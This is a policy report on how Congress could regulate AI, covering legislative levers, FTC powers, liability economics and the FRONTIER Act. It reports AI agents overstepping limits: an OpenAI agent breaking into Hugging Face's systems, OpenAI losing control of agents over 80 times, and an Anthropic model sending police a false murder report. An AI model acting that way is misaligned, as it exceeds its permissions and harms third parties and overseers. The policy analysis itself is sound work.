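# How Congress can pursue AI safety, security and innovation, separately or together

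## The three goals and the powers Congress has

The United States has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Federal agencies apply older statutes to it, presidents have issued and withdrawn orders about it, and states have written their own laws. Only Congress can set rules that bind companies in every state and outlast a change of president. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes several options for Congress. Lawmakers could pursue safety, which means averting risks to people. They could focus on security, or try to speed up innovation, perhaps alongside voluntary commitments from industry. They could also combine these aims or leave things as they are.

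The analysts' report describes each goal in little more than a phrase and excludes computing chips, data centers and export controls. Those three subjects make up much of what Congress now debates as security, so the policy options for them have to come from other sources.

### What each goal means in practice

Safety is the easiest of the three goals to define. The Congressional Research Service uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition, under which a safe system does not harm human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. One example of harm is an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself) breaking into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Safety measures typically place a duty on the developer. Two days after OpenAI said it was responsible for the break-in,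 Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down.

Security concerns who else gets the technology. For example, a Chinese military laboratory might train its models on American chips, and the typical measure against this is a ban on selling them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes one such bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose latest version would permanently bar sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

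Innovation can stall when a university group has a good idea but cannot pay for computing time. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation opened a two-year pilot, the National AI Research Resource, to help researchers, students and small firms with this problem. A bill in the current Congress, H.R. 2385, would establish the program in law.

Some measures serve two goals at once, such as protecting a model's weights, the numbers that developers adjust during training and that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and can often train away the developer's restraints. A law requiring developers to guard weights against theft would serve security by keeping them from foreign intelligence services, and safety by keeping them from criminal gangs that want an unrestrained model for attacking hospitals. The Commerce Department also wrote a rule controlling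 exports of certain advanced weights that developers keep private, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

The main debate is over safety and innovation. Supporters of broad federal rules expect them to help innovation by giving companies legal certainty and increasing public trust in their products. Opponents think the industry already regulates itself and expect compliance costs to fall hardest on startups while China catches up. Other analysts call the choice between safety and innovation a false one and want targeted rules that vary by application. Part of the disagreement is about how much a given duty costs and how much trust it builds. Both vary from rule to rule, which is a reason to consider each policy instrument separately.

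### The levers

Congress's most direct power is to order companies to act. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes. It also requires online platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours after someone reports it.

When Congress issues a command, it often leaves the details to an agency. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill from the previous Congress (2023–24), would have directed the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, to make large companies assess how their automated decision systems affect people. Delegating the details lets specialists work out what legislators cannot foresee and revise the rules later, but it also lets the next administration change them in a different direction.

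The same bill would have created a Bureau of Technology inside the commission. Congress can go much further. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to revoke the license. Critics replied that licensing would make it harder for startups and open-source developers to enter the field.

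Funding is a less visible way for Congress to act. Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported that the fiscal 2026 spending package then before Congress included at least $55 million for AI measurement science at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and $30 million for the research computing pilot. The package also allowed up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models and writes voluntary guidance. A minimum obliges an agency to spend the money, while "up to" lets it spend far less.

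Congress can also gather information by holding committee hearings and issuing subpoenas for documents and testimony. Stanford HAI counted 102 witnesses at AI hearings in 2025, up from 5 in 2017, and industry's share of witnesses rose from 13 percent in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37 percent in the current one. But gathering information does not ensure that agencies act on it. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies that had not fully met federal AI requirements. In May 2025 it still listed 31 as open.

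Finally, Congress can override state law, which is called preemption. It can set a federal floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a federal ceiling, which does not. Preemption is unusual among Congress's powers because it can help companies without federal spending. It does this by sparing them from differing state requirements, but it also removes whatever protection those requirements gave.

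### Where a rule can aim

Whichever power it uses, Congress has to choose what to target. The Congressional Research Service distinguished rules for AI technology itself, for its use in every sector, and for its use in a single sector.

A law aimed at the technology has to specify which models it covers. The usual criterion is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while adjusting a model's weights. More training compute has generally produced more capable models, and developers can estimate it before training starts. The main bills therefore use a compute threshold to define a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model.

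President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Reportedly, no model in use at the time had reached it. By May 2025 the research group Epoch AI had found one that had, xAI's Grok-3, and many models above 10^25, the level at which European Union law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but it covers more models each year whether or not they are more dangerous, and it misses dangerous models trained with less computation.

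A rule for every sector applies to types of decisions, regardless of the software used to make them. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have covered automated decisions about matters such as housing, credit and jobs, whether or not AI made them, so it did not depend on a definition of AI. Critics pointed out that its duties would have applied only to large companies, although many small vendors sell similar systems to state and local governments.

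Sector-specific rules have the advantage of a regulator that already knows the industry. A bipartisan House task force endorsed this approach in December 2024, and the next month the Food and Drug Administration drafted guidance on using AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety and effectiveness. But frontier models aren't specific to any sector. A bank regulator can police how a bank uses a chatbot, and it has little say over how the developer trained or tested the underlying model. That is the main reason the bills about catastrophic risk would regulate the technology itself rather than its use in one sector.

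### How a bill becomes law

A bill goes first to a committee that handles its subject, and according to UCF's *Congress*, a university textbook chapter, committees are more likely to kill a bill than to pass it. AI bills are even harder to pass because the commerce, science, judiciary, energy and armed services committees can all claim part of the subject.

To pass, most bills need a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 of the 100 senators, because 41 senators can prevent a final vote. Both chambers must agree to identical text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. A vetoed bill becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber votes to override, which takes 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone votes. Successful overrides are rare, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S.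 Congress*, so Congress usually has to accommodate the president before passing a bill.

Because of these hurdles, lawmakers attach AI provisions to must-pass bills, which Congress expects to enact no matter what. The best known is the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The fiscal 2026 version was the 65th in an unbroken yearly series, according to Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that negotiators released the agreed text on December 8, 2025, as an amendment to an unrelated bill, the House passed it 312–112 two days later, the Senate passed it 77–20 on December 17, and the president signed it the next day.

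That is ten days for 1,259 pages. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) finds that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has passed as part of the annual defense bill. A provision added late gets little scrutiny, and on the final vote members cannot vote against it without voting against the whole bill.

### What Congress has enacted

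Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills containing the term "artificial intelligence" since January 2017. The Congressional Research Service found that fewer than 30 had become law as of May 2025. Nearly half of those were AI provisions in spending or defense bills, and none created broad powers to regulate the development or use of AI.

The analysts judged the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 to be arguably the most expansive. Congress enacted it as one division of the fiscal 2021 defense bill, overriding a veto by President Trump that had nothing to do with AI. The act wrote into law the American AI Initiative, which had begun under a 2019 executive order. It also created an office to support federal AI activities, a committee to coordinate the agencies, and an outside advisory committee that produced over 30 reports between 2022 and 2024. It directed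 the National Science Foundation to support a network of AI research institutes. All of these duties fall on the government, and the act placed no new obligations on companies that train AI models.

Later counts are in the same range. Stanford HAI found 25 AI-related federal laws from 2016 through 2025, the most of any G20 country. It counted a large bill with many AI provisions only once, and cautioned that the number of laws is a poor guide to their significance. South Korea, with 17 laws, has a general framework law on AI, which the United States lacks.

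The defense law for fiscal 2026 shows how much a count of AI legislation depends on the method. Stanford counts it as one law. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in it, while ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*, from a research group at Georgetown University, collected 37 AI-related sections. Like the 2020 act, these provisions mostly govern the government itself. Many are meant to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI, and others require it to write standards for its own use of AI.

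Congress enacted little AI legislation in 2026. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list as of August 3, shows one enacted measure, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and pages of pending ones. On December 3, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026), President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up federal permits for energy and infrastructure projects. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reports that under the act, new data centers must have plans to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or build their own power supply. This requirement applies to companies in the AI business, but it concerns their electricity. No federal statute yet sets safety rules for training, testing or releasing a frontier model.

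### Orders and statutes

Presidents can act faster than Congress. President Biden's order of October 30, 2023 directed over 50 federal agencies to take more than 100 actions. It also imposed reporting duties on private companies under the Defense Production Act, an older law that gives the president powers over industry. Developers of models above the 10^26 threshold had to report to the government on training, testing and ownership, and anyone with very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, which ended the reporting duties. Congress had not voted to create or end them.

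A president cannot repeal a statute alone. Repeal has to go through the committees, the 60 votes and the signature, just as enactment did, and the 2020 act has survived two changes of president. But a statute protects only what it specifies. The AI in Government Act, also passed in 2020, required the Office of Management and Budget to issue guidance on how agencies use AI, and two memoranda with different priorities have complied with it. The Biden administration's memorandum of March 2024 dealt at length with risks to the public's rights and safety. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with one that told agencies to accelerate their use of AI while keeping risk management practices.

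In June 2026 the administration used export controls to limit access to a new AI model. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that appointees were deciding company by company who got access: "No law. No process. No oversight." According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), several legislators saw the episode as an opening for Congress to take back authority over AI.

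Durability is a drawback when the technology changes every few months, since correcting an outdated compute threshold in a statute takes a new statute. One remedy is a sunset, a date on which a provision expires unless Congress renews it. A sunset forces a review and reverses the effect of deadlock, because 41 senators can end a rule by blocking its renewal, whereas they could otherwise keep it in place by blocking its repeal.

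### The Congress that sits from January 2027

The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that have not passed by then must be reintroduced in the next one. Democrats won control of both chambers in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. As of December 1, Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice.

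Those majorities are large but too small for Democrats to legislate alone. They are four votes short of 60 in the Senate, and to override a veto they would need 11 more senators and 31 more representatives. President Trump, who remains in office until January 2029, said after the election that he did not want to spend two years vetoing everything, but he also threatened to strike down the Democrats' agenda, according to WHYY's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep*. An AI statute in this period will need Republican votes and very probably his signature.

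On its own, the majority can run the committees, set the agenda and issue subpoenas. The law firm Akin, in its reading of the results, *A Political Shakeup* (2026), expects that a comprehensive AI framework will be hard to advance. It sees better prospects for narrower proposals on cyber, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for monitoring, auditing and reporting duties on frontier developers.

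Congress has not settled which committee would write such a bill. Hakeem Jeffries, in line to become Speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, and by November some incoming committee leaders were reportedly lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on December 1 over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said where he stands. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, but it has no formal power to move a bill.

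## Using existing agencies and lawsuits

Congress can choose not to pass any law aimed at AI. Companies would still have to obey existing statutes that govern their products and conduct, and the people they harm could still sue them. The Congressional Research Service lists this as one option, along with some small measures that would make it work better. This is close to what the country does now, so it can be judged on its record.

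### What agencies can already do

In April 2023, four federal bodies, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, said that their existing powers cover automated systems. For example, a lender that turns down applicants because of their race breaks the same law whether a loan officer or a computer model makes the decision.

Agencies differ in when they can step in. A company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a new drug or most of the riskier medical devices, including software that looks for tumors in scans, so the FDA can demand evidence before the product goes on sale. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices most consumer products, including chatbots, but companies don't need its permission to launch them, so it usually acts after something has gone wrong.

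### The Rite Aid case

From 2012 to 2020 the drugstore chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, employees built a watchlist of tens of thousands of people by uploading pictures, many of them blurry stills from security cameras or phones. When the software matched a customer's face to a picture, staff received an alert on their phones. Most entries carried the instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system.

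Many of the matches were wrong. In one five-day period the system sent more than 900 alerts for a single picture, from over 130 stores between New York and Seattle. Employees followed innocent customers, searched them, and accused them of theft in front of their families. According to the FTC, false matches were more likely at stores in areas where the largest group of residents was Black or Asian than in areas where it was white.

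The FTC was able to act against Rite Aid's use of facial recognition in its shops without a statute that set standards for it. The agency argued that the company had acted unfairly by using the system without taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Rite Aid had not asked its vendors whether they had tested how accurate the software was, even though one vendor's terms expressly disclaimed any promise of accuracy. It ignored its own rules on picture quality, barely trained staff about false matches, and did not track how often they happened. The FTC also charged Rite Aid with breaking a 2010 FTC order on data security.

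In December 2023 the commissioners voted 3–0 to file the complaint in federal court with a proposed settlement. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years and required it to delete the pictures and any algorithms it had developed from them. The company also had to meet strict conditions if it ever used a similar system again. Rite Aid disputed the facial recognition allegations and said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, according to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*.

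The case shows that a general law can reach an AI system its drafters never imagined. But the settlement came eleven years after the first cameras were installed, and the terms the FTC announced included no fine and no compensation for the customers whom staff had wrongly accused.

### What the FTC can and cannot order

The FTC's main power comes from a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. According to the FTC's (2025) overview of its authority, a practice is deceptive if it involves a claim or omission that matters to consumers and is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

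The FTC can investigate by demanding documents, written answers and testimony, and a court can enforce its demands. If the FTC finds a violation, it can bring the case before an administrative judge and, if it wins, order the company to stop. It can also ask a federal court for an injunction. The most useful remedies against an AI developer may be terms like those Rite Aid accepted, such as deleting algorithms, submitting to outside assessments, or shutting down a system if its risks cannot be controlled.

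The limits are considerable:

- **Fines.** The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the ban. It can seek fines from a company that breaks an existing order, knowingly violates a specific FTC rule, or knowingly does what the FTC has already ruled unlawful in a litigated case against someone else.
- **Compensation.** To win money for consumers after an administrative order, it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. In 2021 the Supreme Court closed a quicker route through the injunction power.
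- **Rules for everyone.** It can write rules against unfair or deceptive practices only where it has reason to think the practice is prevalent, and only after hearings that allow some cross-examination.
- **Who it covers.** Banks, common carriers and most nonprofit organizations fall outside its authority.

The FTC also has no power to license AI developers or to make them test a model before they release it.

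### The 2026 inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

On September 25, 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said the United States should use its existing legal tools on AI agents that get into other people's computer systems. He refused to describe agents as having wills of their own and suggested that the developers who instruct them would be liable, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. Reports of a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for safety, followed within a week.

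In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are like subpoenas but can also require written answers. The FTC asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reports that the demands ran to 50 pages and also covered promotional materials, and that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies.

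The FTC's interest in promotional materials points to deception, the easier of its two theories to prove. If a company told customers that its safeguards were strong and its own records contradict that, the FTC has a conventional deception case. Unfairness is harder to prove because the legal test concerns injury to consumers, and the direct victim of the July attack was another company, Hugging Face. Other incidents fit even less well. UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives* reports that one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false murder report in July, which is alarming but not obviously a consumer injury. The inquiries could also end without legal action, as many FTC investigations do.

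How the FTC uses its powers depends heavily on who runs it. In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson dissented from an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that punishing the maker of a general-purpose tool for what its customers might do with it stretched the law. By the end of 2025 the FTC, with Ferguson as chair, had canceled the order, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. His dissent is compatible with his position on OpenAI, whose agents were doing the company's own testing. But together the two positions suggest that this FTC might not pursue a developer whose customer used a model to attack a hospital.

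### Three small improvements

The Congressional Research Service describes some steps that would strengthen this approach without putting new duties on companies. The simplest is an audit of what each agency can already do. In 2020, the White House budget office directed agencies to list their statutory powers over AI and any regulatory barriers to its use, but few appear to have published full answers. Congress could repeat the request, write it into law, or assign the audit to the Government Accountability Office.

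Congress could also require agencies to publish guidance on how their existing rules apply to AI. The FDA has published draft guidance on AI-generated evidence about drugs. Guidance usually does not bind companies, but small firms with few lawyers can use it to learn what the regulator will look for.

The most ambitious step is a single federal policy that spells out each agency's responsibilities for AI safety. The model is the 1986 Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which agencies last updated in 2017. It divides the work by a product's use, without creating a new regulator for genetic engineering. The Department of Agriculture considers whether a new plant could become a pest or harm crops. The Environmental Protection Agency covers pesticides, including those that plants produce. The FDA covers food, animal feed and drugs. Corn engineered to make its own insecticide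 therefore concerns all three agencies, and each considers a different question under a law it already enforces.

A framework like this can only divide up powers that Congress has already granted. That worked reasonably well for biotechnology because its companies mostly sell seeds, pesticides and medicines, which older statutes cover. A frontier model has no single purpose, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing, when there was no product for an agency to regulate. An AI framework could settle which agencies handle medical chatbots or automated lending, but it would leave no agency responsible for the frontier model itself. Documenting that gap might still be useful to Congress.

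### How liability works, and where it fails

The other after-the-fact tool is a lawsuit by the person harmed. Such lawsuits are meant to compensate that person and to deter harm, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. Most of this law is state law made by judges.

Under negligence, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which roughly means that it skipped a precaution worth its cost. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to some product defects. They have not settled how far it extends to AI models.

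Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A safeguard costing $30 million a year would cut the chance to 1 in 5,000, and the expected harm to $20 million. Spending $30 million to avoid $80 million of expected harm is clearly worthwhile. Whether a company under strict liability would do it depends on what it expects to pay:

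| Developer | Expected yearly cost without the safeguard | Expected yearly cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay the full $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| Has only $2 billion | $2 million | $30.4 million |
| Can pay in full, but victims can prove causation only one time in four | $25 million | $35 million |

Only the first developer saves money by buying the safeguard. The second would go bankrupt in a catastrophe whatever it does, so it treats a $100 billion loss as a $2 billion one. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. The problem is worst for startups, but it also affects very large companies. A company worth a trillion dollars would lose much of its market value in the same disaster that produced the claims.

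The third developer escapes liability because plaintiffs must prove causation. A family suing over a suicide has to show that the person, who may have been ill for years, would not have died without the chatbot's replies. After a cyberattack, the victims may never learn which model the attackers used, and the developer can argue that the attackers are to blame.

Negligence would give the first developer the same reason to buy the safeguard, but the developer would then owe nothing for the remaining $20 million of expected harm, which the public would bear. If the model earned $15 million a year after paying for the safeguard, the company would keep selling it under negligence and withdraw it under strict liability. This is the main argument for strict liability where the remaining risk is large. Opponents reply that strict liability would also drive out useful products whose benefits go mostly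 to the public.

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy when firms couldn't pay the damages they might owe, since premiums make them pay for the risk in advance. But insurers may not be able to cover losses as large as those AI could cause. Congress requires nuclear reactor operators to carry private insurance and to contribute to a shared pool after a major accident, and it caps their liability above that. Congress has not created a similar arrangement for AI.

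### The bills in Congress

Two Senate bills would change AI liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, from Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would give people and businesses a federal right to sue AI developers and deployers for harm their systems cause. It would also require foreign developers to name an agent to receive legal papers, because a suit against a Chinese company may never get started without one. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, would shield certain developers from civil suits if they meet set conditions. Business opinion is also divided, and Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for AI liability rules in a roadmap that Lau and colleagues describe.

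Child protection has more momentum. On June 29, the House passed the KIDS Act, a package that would, among other things, make chatbot providers tell minors that they are talking to an AI system. The narrower GUARD Act, which Hawley introduced with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would require chatbots to verify users' ages and make certain disclosures. Steptoe's list from the summer of 2026 showed that it had only been introduced, like the AI LEAD and RISE Acts. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in January, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who make or distribute them.

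These bills also differ on who could enforce them. Some proposals, such as the Youth AI Privacy Act from Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, would let the FTC, the states and private individuals sue. Private suits do not depend on an agency's priorities, so consumer groups tend to want them and companies tend to resist them.

### The states against OpenAI

State attorneys general have used their states' consumer protection laws to sue OpenAI. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, accusing OpenAI of concealing serious risks while aggressively marketing ChatGPT, according to Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued, each in its own courts. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm, reinforced delusions and gave harmful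 medical advice, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT treats young users. They also want the courts to restrict OpenAI's work on models that can improve themselves unless the company can ensure that those models share human values.

California's suit, filed on November 16, is mostly about the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI tested its models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting agents enter other people's systems. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that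 harms a whole community. California wants court-ordered changes, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

That last figure shows how poorly old penalties can suit AI cases. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted every user who saw a misleading statement, the penalty could reach billions of dollars, so the outcome may depend on how a judge counts violations.

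OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on any of the states' allegations.

### Is this enough?

The best argument for relying on existing law is that it costs nothing to companies that harm nobody. It needs no definition of AI and no compute threshold that goes out of date, and the court sees what happened before it decides what the company should have done. Ferguson thinks Congress should wait until existing law proves insufficient, and even then should not listen only to the leading companies about how to regulate them. Relying on existing law is reasonable for harms like Rite Aid's, where the responsible company is easy to identify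 and the damage is limited.

The claim that relying on existing law adds no new burden is weaker. When Congress does nothing, states act, and ten of them are now asking ten sets of courts to decide how one company should run its products and research. The courts' orders could conflict, and a small developer in the same position could not afford to fight every case. How far federal law should override state law is a separate decision, but leaving federal law unchanged does not spare companies from regulation.

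The more serious objection is that agencies and courts act after the damage is done. Some companies improve after they are sued. In August 2026, after Florida and many families had sued it, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections, though outsiders can't tell how much the lawsuits influenced that decision. But improving after a catastrophe would be too late, and judging by the calculation above, the threat of having to pay for one is probably a weak deterrent.

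Existing law also has gaps that agencies cannot fill. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee in the fall of 2026 that hacking laws are therefore poorly suited to AI agents. If OpenAI's staff did not intend their agents to break into Hugging Face, it is unclear whether anyone committed a crime under the statute, and only Congress can change its wording.

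## Safety plans, incident reports and outside audits

Agencies and courts mostly respond after an AI system has hurt someone. A law could instead require frontier developers to write down how they will prevent a catastrophe, let outsiders check that they follow the plan, and warn the government when something goes wrong. The most detailed such bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, so it will probably lapse in January. Trahan is already revising it.

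The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving someone help with a biological or cyber weapon that they could not get from public sources, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The bill does not cover harm that builds up slowly across many users, like the self-harm cases in the states' suits against OpenAI.

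### Which companies it covers

The bill's lowest tier covers every frontier developer, with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Two higher tiers add revenue and spending tests, which include affiliates and cover the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

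Here is how the bill would treat three invented companies, each of which has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations:

| Company | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallco | $30 million | $600 million | Frontier developer | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model it deploys; report critical safety incidents |
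| Midco | $900 million | $4 billion | Large | Smallco's duties, plus a published safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and registration |
| Bigco | $70 billion | $60 billion | Very large | Midco's duties, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, praised this design for sparing startups, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026). It does spare startups, but it also spares some companies that aren't small, because a company must pass both tests to move up a tier. A laboratory that had raised $8 billion from investors, spent all of it on training and sold nothing would be in the same tier as Smallco. That laboratory would still have to report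 incidents, but it would publish nothing while it used its model internally, because a transparency report is due only when a company makes a model available to outsiders.

Even Smallco's transparency report may contain little about catastrophic risk. It must include the results of any catastrophic risk assessments the company carried out under its safety framework, but the bill does not require Smallco to have one.

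The bill deals poorly with aging compute thresholds. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review them at least every two years and could raise but not lower them. Raising them would help exempt harmless models. But if someone built a model as dangerous as today's best with 5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, the Under Secretary could not bring it under the law, and Congress would have to amend the statute.

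### From safety plan to penalty

Midco's central duty would be to write a frontier AI framework, a plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements for these plans. Midco would have to publish its plan within a year of enactment, or within 90 days of entering the large tier if that came later.

The plan must explain how Midco decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it tests for them, and how the results affect its decisions to release the model or use it internally. It must also explain how Midco protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents, uses outside assessors, and manages staff to make sure they follow the plan.

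Midco must then follow its plan, because the bill requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Suppose the plan lets only 40 named employees access the weights, and the next yearly audit finds that 300 people had access for 60 days. Midco could owe up to $60 million, because violating the plan is illegal and each day counts as a separate violation with a penalty of up to $1 million.

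The auditor cannot have a financial interest in Midco, and Midco cannot make the fee depend on the result. Midco must give the auditor access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, but can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on site without taking notes. The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the plan.

Midco must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact trade secrets, details of its safeguards, and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to explain each redaction, keep the redacted text for at least five years, and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The U.S. attorney general can sue for the penalty and a court order requiring Midco to comply. A state attorney general who has signed up to receive the bill's reports can sue too, unless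 the federal government is already suing over the same violations.

The penalty cap is the same for every company. A year of violations could cost at most $365 million for each duty a company breaks. That is more than Midco's average yearly revenue of $300 million, but under 2 percent of Bigco's.

Critics of frameworks object that companies write the rules they will be judged by. The FRONTIER Act makes this worse in one respect, because a company that must keep its promises has a reason to promise less. If Midco had committed only to "appropriate access controls," the auditor might have found no violation. Midco could also weaken its plan, publish a justification within 30 days, and pass its next audit against the weaker version. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements are the main protection against both vague promises and later weakening. They would prevent Midco from substituting a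 vague phrase if they required a list of people with access to the weights, but not if they only required a company to "address" security.

### What California's law shows so far

California already requires much of this under its frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, large developers must publish frameworks, review them every year, and publish a transparency report before they release or modify a frontier model. The law's list of catastrophic risks is nearly the same as the FRONTIER Act's, but California does not require a yearly independent audit.

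Most of the leading companies already had safety plans. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Twenty companies had promised to write one under voluntary commitments linked to the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. A legal duty is therefore likely to affect what happens when the best-known developers break their plans more than whether they have them.

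Companies send their incident reports and their assessments of risk from internal use of their models to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the state exempts both from its public records law. The office must produce anonymized summaries of incidents starting in January 2027. Until then, outsiders can read companies' safety plans but have little way to learn how often the safeguards fail. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, and its yearly anonymized summaries would start in January 2028.

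### Is the plan good enough?

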